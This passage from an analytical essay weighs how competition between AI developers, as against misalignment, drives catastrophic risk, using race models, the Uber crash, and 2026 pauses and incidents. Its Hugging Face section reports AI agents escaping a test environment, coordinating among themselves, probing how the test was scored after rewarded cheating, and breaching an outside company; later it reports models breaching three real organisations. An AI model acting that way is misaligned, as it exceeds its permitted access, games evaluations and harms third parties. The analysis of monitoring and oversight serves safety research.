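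The scale would move many AI scenarios out of the accident category. If a company's leaders believe that their system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and release it anyway, they are taking a known risk, and they are reckless if the risk is unreasonable. They might then cite competition as a defence, arguing that the risk is reasonable because a less careful rival would otherwise release a similar system first.

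Ashton discusses a related case in which a father throws his child from a burning house. The father knows the fall will cause serious injury, but the child would otherwise die, and the law should not treat him as intending the harm. The company's defence is weaker if its own progress is partly why its rivals are hurrying.

Lawyers also disagree about the order of the scale. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* questions the assumption that intending harm should carry greater liability than knowingly risking it.

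A more serious limitation for AI is that the scale grades one person's state of mind at a time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice", even while completing every safety process. If that is right, perhaps no individual in such an organisation is even negligent, and the failure would again be classed as an accident. Strict liability, which Ashton places below negligence, could apply to such an organisation, but only because it requires proof of harm and not of fault.

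The legal terms are better for assigning blame, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how much of the risk comes from competition and how much from misalignment, because one catastrophe can involve a reckless executive, a negligent regulator and a misaligned system.

### Attributable share

Epidemiologists have a measure for harms with several causes. The attributable share, which they call the attributable fraction, is the fraction of a risk that would disappear if one cause were removed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as the overall risk minus the risk without the cause, divided by the overall risk:

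share = (*P*(*D*) − *P*(*D* | no exposure)) / *P*(*D*)

Here *P*(*D*) is the probability of the disease and "exposure" is contact with the cause, such as smoking.

Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but would be 2% without a race between developers and 0% without misalignment. The race then accounts for (10 − 2)/10, or 80%, of the risk, and misalignment accounts for (10 − 0)/10, or 100%. The two shares add up to 180%.

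| What the catastrophe requires | Percentage points | Removed by ending the race | Removed by ending misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both misalignment and the race | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The race only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because eight of the ten points need both causes. Removing either cause would prevent those eight points, so they count towards both shares.

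Real diseases behave in the same way. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite worldwide estimates that attribute 39.1% of deaths from cancer of the oesophagus to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body weight and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8%. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, treats such overlap as an opportunity, because a disease with several causes can be prevented in several ways.

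Lee and Wu show how to make the parts add up to 100% by giving each combination of causes its own row. In the AI example, misalignment alone would get 20%, misalignment together with the race would get 80%, and the race alone would get 0%. But such a table is easy to misread. For deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, Lee and Wu attribute 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone and 27.1% to betel and smoking together. Ending betel chewing would therefore prevent 45.6% of the deaths, more than twice the figure in the row for betel alone. Likewise, ending the race would remove 80% of the AI risk, although the row for the race alone shows 0%.

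One could also remove the causes one after the other. If the race is removed first, it gets credit for eight points and misalignment for two. If misalignment is removed first, it gets all ten and the race gets none. Averaging the two orders gives four points to the race and six to misalignment. All three divisions add up to ten, and the example gives no reason to prefer one. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who held that dividing up causation in this way is meaningless when several forces jointly produce an outcome.

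Levine points out that a cause's attributable share tends to grow as its definition broadens. For example, counting any age above 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could produce a share of 100%, which would be uninformative. If "structure" includes every incentive a developer has, its share of AI risk will also be close to 100%, since hardly anyone builds AI without an incentive. Krueger's "large majority" is therefore difficult to assess without a narrower definition of structure. Defenders of takeover estimates face the same difficulty if they count every unwanted behaviour of an AI system as misalignment.

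Levine also insists that the share means little unless one specifies how the cause would be removed. Persuading people to eat better and giving them liposuction would both reduce obesity, but with very different effects on deaths. Similarly, "without a race" could mean a treaty or one government taking over all AI development. If a government takeover removed the eight points but added three for the risk of a lasting dictatorship, the total would be 5%, so ending the race this way would halve the risk instead of cutting it by 80%.

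The figure for misalignment also depends on the remedy. David Johnston, another commenter on Krueger's post, worried that solving the alignment problem would leave structural risk in place. Suppose researchers publish an expensive method that reliably prevents misalignment, and racing developers skip it in half of the futures that make up the eight points. Four of the ten points would remain, so publishing the method would remove 60% of the risk, even though misalignment accounts for all of it.

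A table that divides AI risk into parts summing to 100% therefore depends on where the forecaster puts the shared points. If she sorts by the last step, misaligned takeover gets 100% and competition gets nothing, even though the race has an attributable share of 80%. She could instead include a row for competition, like the one in the earlier questionnaire, and put all eight shared points there. Neither version shows what ending the race would achieve. For that, she also has to estimate the probability of catastrophe if the race ended in some specified way.

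## How competition between developers can lead to catastrophe

Estimating how much risk would disappear without a race between developers requires an account of how the race creates risk. Competitive pressure is the incentive to give up safety, or another value, to avoid falling behind rivals. Developers face it while they hurry to finish a powerful system first. It can also continue for years after such systems are in use, because the companies and states that use them also compete.

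### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the race to build AI as a game between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so once a team has won, the risk depends only on its own level of safety.

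The number µ represents the importance of skill. When it is large, teams differ widely in capability, and skimping on precautions gives a team little advantage. The remaining variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

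If a team in this position lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, since the team would have won one race in *n* anyway and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster. Gain and cost are equal when

*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses total safety.

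If two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at total safety, each has a reason to cut its safety. A cut of 0.01 adds 0.01 to a team's expected payoff by raising its chance of winning, and subtracts only 0.005 by raising the risk of disaster. Both teams keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where the gain from another such cut has shrunk to 0.005 and no longer exceeds the loss. Each team still wins half of the races, as it did at the start, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team wanted this outcome, but neither can improve its payoff by being more careful alone.

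Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the greatest risks. As long as µ does not exceed *en* − *e* + 1, the probability of disaster is

1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

For the two teams above this is 1 − 2/6, or 67%.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own to overtake it. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for the two teams is again 67%.

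The table starts from this case and changes one variable at a time, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

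Less enmity and a greater role for skill always reduce the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, the one exception being that more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

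Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them into joint projects and favouring lines of research in which teams gain little by taking risks. They also consider keeping capabilities secret, but warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a disaster is possible and that precautions always slow teams down. But it shows that teams can end up with a high probability of disaster even when they all want to avoid one and fully understand the danger.

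### What changes if one company is careful

Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed that the level of risk would often stay about the same if a single agent behaved differently. The race model can be used to check this. If five teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 know nothing about capabilities, each chooses *s* = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If a company that insists on total safety whatever the others do replaces one of these teams, its score can never rise above zero, and it wins about one race in 5,000. The other four teams choose *s* = 0.25, and the risk is still about 75%.

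With only two teams, the same replacement makes a large difference. The remaining racer knows that its rival is slow, so it can be careful too. If its safety level is *s*, its chance of winning is 1 − *s*²/2 and its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. At that level it wins two races in three, and the probability of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim holds when many developers are closely matched, but not when there are only two. Real cases probably lie in between, and whether the claim holds there depends largely on how quickly a trailing company could catch up if the leader slowed down.

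Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, show how a race between developers can contribute to very different disasters. They are concerned with AI technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, that no group of people could stop, and that humans would not survive. They distinguish five ways it could be deployed. There might be no single team responsible. A responsible team might not recognise how powerful the system is, or that it is misaligned. Or it might know both and either lose control of the system or release it on purpose.

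Development races and other hazardous social conditions come one step earlier in the causal chain. Critch and Krueger think races make each of these events more likely. Hurried teams overlook problems and have less time to secure a system against theft, and a losing army might deploy a dangerous system in desperation.

Critch and Krueger give an example of a disaster for which no single team is responsible. One group runs an AI system that develops machine-learning software online and is harmless only because it lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies the missing ability, and the system finds it. Some people in both groups might have foreseen the combination and still had good commercial reasons to carry on. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon.

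### Competition without a finish line

The race model ends when somebody wins, whereas *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes competition that continues. Critch focuses on "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people take the lead along the way. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member.

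In the main story of the post, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all their work, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people very cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they do harm. Their software was trained for productive business practices, and nobody fully understands its objectives. By the time people agree that these objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

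Critch then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original, companies had stopped using banks. Governments demand detailed reports, some countries relax the rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow them or lose significance. All the versions end the same way because competition removes slower producers. A company that refused to automate would lose its customers to competitors that automated.

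Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains such failures by the roles that a market creates. He would ask whether there are monopolies, unions and effective regulators before asking what a particular firm might do.

War can work similarly. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each threaten total retaliation for any attack, and a faulty detection system sets off a war. Everyone dies whether the system launches the weapons itself or gives a false alarm to human operators who have orders to retaliate. Critch accepts that one could call this war an accident and that more reliable detectors would help, but he says the practice of answering threats with threats is just as much a cause.

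Dafoe's broader idea of value erosion is that if competition can make developers sacrifice safety for performance, it can also make them sacrifice any other value that hinders performance. His present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes how, when one group adopts something advantageous, all the others eventually come under pressure and either adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group. In the long run this could lock in bad values. Dafoe (2022) treats value erosion as one of four clusters of risk, alongside great-power war, the control and alignment of AI, and a cluster that combines inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism.

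Competition erodes a value in this way only if upholding it puts a developer at a disadvantage and rivals are free to abandon it. The argument is therefore weaker for companies within one country, where a privacy law can bind them all, than for competing states.

### Objections to the production story

One reviewer of Critch's post considers it among the most important on the subject but finds some of its assumptions unconvincing. In the post's stories, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers sometimes rebel. Another reviewer thinks that the biggest problems do concern AI agents and that the post distracts from them.

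Several readers made a more basic objection: the companies in the story have owners. If a company's AI manager keeps building factories while the shareholders run out of food, it is not doing what the shareholders want, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense. On this reading, competition explains why people gave badly aligned systems so much control, but well-aligned systems would have prevented the disaster. A forecaster who agreed might reasonably classify the whole story as misaligned takeover.

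In defence of the story, the misalignment could develop gradually and with everyone's consent. Suppose an AI manager regularly consults its company's board. The meetings slow the company down and rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the manager to act without asking. Each board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings. The manager is following its instructions, but it drifts further from what the board would have wanted on reflection. Better alignment methods would make this trade-off less severe, and an agreement between the boards would remove the competitive pressure to make it.

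The size of the competitive disadvantage also matters, and it may be small. Suppose companies reinvest 99% of their returns on average, while one reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on keeping people safe and comfortable. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the generous company has grown about 6,900-fold (10,000^(95/99)), so its share of the economy has fallen by less than a third. If looking after humans costs no more than this, competition would take a very long time to eliminate the companies that do it. The disadvantage is larger if the generous company also has to make decisions more slowly, since speed could decide who gets a contract or wins a war.

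### Why rivals might still be careful

In the race model, developers would suffer from a disaster too, since it leaves the winner with nothing. They cut precautions anyway because, with *e* = 1, coming second is just as bad. Pointing out that developers would also suffer is therefore a good reply only if they think a disaster is much worse than losing. With *e* = 0.1 and two teams at µ = 1, the risk falls to zero when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and to about 10% when every team knows every team's capability. It remains about 39% when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams still take chances.

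A low value of *e* seems natural for a catastrophe that would kill the developers along with everyone else, provided they believe it could happen. The prospect of their own losses restrains developers less when an accident would be smaller and mainly hurt outsiders.

Safety can also help a company compete. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum thread about the model, pointed out that teams may need to make a system safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. An assistant that ignores instructions, for example, is hard to sell. Such precautions make the product better, so subtracting *s* from *c* is wrong for them. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, offers airlines as an example to follow. An airline counts as successful if it is punctual and has not crashed for years.

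Passengers notice crashes, however, and airlines had many chances to learn from them. Customers are much less able to judge whether an AI system would misbehave once it became powerful enough to get away with it. They may reward the kinds of safety they can see and leave developers little commercial reason to pay for the rest. Critch mentions policy research finding that races to the top and to the middle have also happened, and competition probably works differently in different industries.

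Rivals can also agree to slow down together. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that institutions would manage this in time. For example, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer, and an informal community of engineers runs the internet's standards by rough consensus. Evidence for the pessimistic view includes the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing trading algorithms helped to cause. Critch and Krueger recommend preparing for both outcomes without choosing between the two views. Fourteen years would be a long time in AI, but an agreement would need fewer parties than one on carbon emissions because only a few governments have authority over the leading AI companies and chip manufacturers.

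### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

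This is nearly the same calculation that the careful company among five faces. Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. But every other developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody pauses.

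A company's own explanation does not prove its motives. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon that put a $200 million defence contract at risk, although a source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the timing was unrelated. But many people in the industry describe the same pressure. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that acceleration. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

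Within weeks, companies did slow down unilaterally. In August, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

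These pauses count against the simplest version of the argument, in which competition prevents any developer from stopping, but they fit a version in which the pressure varies. Incidents may have persuaded executives that a disaster was more likely, or that it would hurt their own company more than a delay would. In the race model, this would correspond to a lower *e*. The pauses were also short, and those in August covered only some kinds of training.

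On 12 September Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it made no such unconditional commitment on pace, where acting alone would hurt it most. Huamani and Chan observe that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, and list domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to doing it together.

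Six companies then signed a voluntary White House accord on controls on 29 September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*. On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones limits how fast anyone may develop AI, but they could weaken the pressure to cut corners if the auditors are strict and every signatory complies.

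Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by competition than the summer pauses. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so it had new investors to satisfy. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

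Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei thought voluntary measures by individual companies were insufficient and asked for a federal law. A company with a lead of several months can give up six weeks without losing its place, so the delay is compatible with both strong and weak competitive pressure. An extension long enough to let a rival overtake Anthropic would be much better evidence that the pressure is weak.

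## How pressure inside organisations turns into accidents

In the race model, each team chooses one level of safety, as if it were a single person. In a real company, safety depends on many smaller decisions by engineers, supervisors and on-call staff, most of whom are not thinking about rivals when they make them. If competition causes accidents, it has to do so by influencing these decisions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues make organisational risk one of the four categories in their taxonomy of AI risks. The best-documented case of pressure inside an organisation leading to an accident is still the Uber crash of 2018.

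### The Uber crash, explained three ways

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had issued only *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* and had warned that it might correct the details. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after their essay and supports a rather different account.

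The crash was partly a failure of the system. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. As designed, the system delayed braking for one second, then sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

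The operator was also at fault. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

But she was not the only operator to break the rule against phones. Uber rarely checked the video from inside its cars, yet it caught 18 operators breaking the rule in less than a year. People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A different operator might well have been looking away too, which is the kind of situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind.

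The third explanation is the company's incentives. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's note-taking, and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, and the head of operations was also the safety manager. Regulators did little to counter these incentives. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. The NTSB listed both Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors.

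| Question | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car detect her in time? | Yes, early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash | It detected an object in time, but predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact |
| What had Uber disabled? | The emergency brake | Volvo's own emergency braking, and for one second the braking of Uber's system |
| Why? | Engineers feared looking bad beside competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive | Volvo's system interfered with Uber's, and Uber worried about false alarms |
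| What was the main cause? | Career and market pressures | The operator's distraction, with safety culture contributing |

The essay treats Volvo's and Uber's braking systems as one. Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

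The one-second delay in Uber's system probably mattered less. If the system had started braking immediately, but within Uber's limits on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. The engineers may also have had a safety reason to fear false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, and needless hard braking makes that more likely.

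None of this disproves the essay's claim about motives. The NTSB didn't mention competitors or the chief executive in its findings, but an engineer who honestly cited false alarms might still have cared more about them because a demonstration was approaching. Uber's actions after the crash are more informative. Within nine months it had changed its radar frequency, arranged with Volvo which braking commands took priority, and put a second operator back in each car. The technical obstacle was therefore real, but Uber could have removed it earlier by spending time and money. This suggests that safety was a low priority, though it doesn't show that competitors were the reason.

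### Telling pressure from error

Uber's engineers had to decide how to respond to warnings that might be false, and AI developers face the same decision when a monitoring tool flags something odd. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *L* the loss from ignoring a real one, and *C* the cost of stopping for a false one. Stopping is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

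*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 99, people should stop whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1%. If a race makes delay five times as costly, the threshold rises to 5/104, or about 4.8%, and people would no longer stop for a warning with a 3% chance of being real. The threshold also rises if outsiders bear most of the damage. If *C* is 1 but a company counts only a third of *L*, its threshold is about 3%.

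Someone under pressure may judge the danger correctly and carry on anyway because they would lose too much by stopping, whereas someone who makes a plain error misjudges the danger. To tell which happened, an investigator needs to know what people believed at the time and what they thought they would lose by delaying. If someone wrote a memo acknowledging the danger but citing the launch date as a reason to continue, that would be strong evidence of pressure. So would a record of people stopping work after warnings in quiet months but carrying on after similar warnings before a release. The two causes can still be hard to tell apart, because people who would suffer from a delay may persuade themselves that the warning is false.

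### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how accidents can happen without unusual pressure or gross error. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, an indicator light suggested that it had closed, and the operators, misled about the state of the reactor, cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was manageable on its own, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

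Perrow thought two properties made such accidents unavoidable. The first is complex interaction, where parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, where one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the design, however rarely they happen. He warned that extra safety devices create more interactions, and he thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

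The main rival theory came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley, who studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few disasters, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and treated small anomalies as signs of larger trouble. Even a junior sailor could halt a landing if they saw something wrong on a carrier's deck.

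Both theories have well-known weaknesses. Perrow's is hard to refute, because after an accident one can nearly always find some complexity to blame. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had already succeeded. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's explained that history better. The organisations in the Berkeley studies also faced little commercial competition. A navy can cancel a day's flying without losing customers, so the success of these organisations may not carry over to companies in a race.

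Perrow's theory predicts that even careful AI companies will have serious incidents once they run many capable agents on shared computer systems. Its remedy is to loosen the coupling by isolating systems and slowing them down. The Berkeley research predicts large differences between companies, with fewer incidents where staff report anomalies and have the authority to stop work. A fair comparison would have to account for how many risky tests each company runs and how hard it looks for incidents, since companies that look less will report fewer.

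### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so they would not hide the models' full abilities. The agents escaped the test environment and shared what they learned with each other. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that analysed the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

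The accident category captures much of this. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to misaligned behaviour. Training had rewarded some earlier forms of cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

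OpenAI's technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents combined. This fits Perrow's concept of complex interaction well, but it fits his concept of tight coupling less well because the company had weeks to act.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
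| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice until after an alert on 19 July |

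Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a company that missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The Berkeley research would lead one to look for this failure, since people close to the work had noticed the anomaly but those in charge did not learn of it. OpenAI's remedies are consistent with that research. It is clarifying who may stop a test, and responders must now pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes stopping the default, so an individual no longer has to justify the delay.

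The evidence for competitive pressure is thinner. The most suggestive detail is that OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI switched off safeguards that block a model's actions because it wanted to measure the model's full abilities. That does not explain the missing monitoring, since watching a model need not change its score. Haste could explain it, but so could cost or a simple mistake.

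OpenAI blames weak escalation and does not attribute these decisions to deadlines or rivals. It has an interest in how people explain the incident, although it has published details that embarrass it. The outside analysis by METR and Redwood cannot settle whether deadlines or rivals influenced the decisions, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then the staff had seen the warnings of May and June and decided how to respond.

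The messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June would be much more useful. The cause was probably pressure if they show that someone recognised the danger but worried about delaying a model, and probably error if they show that everyone took the activity for a harmless quirk of the test. Records of whether anyone had asked for these tests to be monitored, and why the company had not done so, would also help. OpenAI did pause training afterwards, so it could accept a delay once it took the danger seriously. This slightly favours the view that staff had underestimated *p* in June, although the breach also gave the company a much stronger reason to stop.

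### Misconfigured tests and a shared contractor

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. A misconfigured test is close to a textbook accident, because somebody set it up wrongly and the remedy is to set it up correctly. Pressure becomes a more plausible cause if staff noticed an early breach and left the tests running to keep a release on schedule. If nobody noticed for months, the original mistake may have been innocent, but it would still matter whether the company had cut back on checking to save time.

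Meta and Google also had incidents in 2026, both involving tests run by Irregular, a contractor that assesses the security risks of AI models. Treating each incident as a separate accident makes it easy to miss what they have in common. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of a faulty test. The chance that both have a fault is 1% if they build their tests independently, but 10% if both rely on one contractor whose setup has a 10% chance of a fault. The expected number of incidents is 0.2 either way, but with a shared contractor they tend to happen together.

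Two incidents with a common supplier are therefore weaker evidence of an industry-wide decline in care than two independent ones would be. Competition could still have contributed, for instance if developers accepted the contractor's assurances because checking the tests themselves would have taken too long. The contracts and correspondence would show who was responsible for isolating the models, and whether anyone asked for more time and was refused. If the incidents stop once the contractor corrects its setup, while the developers' deadlines stay just as tight, the setup was probably the main cause.

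## How people could lose control gradually as AI replaces them in institutions

The breaches of 2026 happened on particular days, and staff could stop the tests once they understood what was going on. A slower loss of control might have no particular day when people could recognize it and stop it. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, including David Krueger, argues that this could happen even if developers learned to make every AI system do what its designers intended. They also presented the argument that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

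### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote, sue and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that institutions cannot run without people. A company needs staff, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A religion or political movement needs people to follow it and pass it on. Leaders who treat these people badly enough lose the work and consent they rely on.

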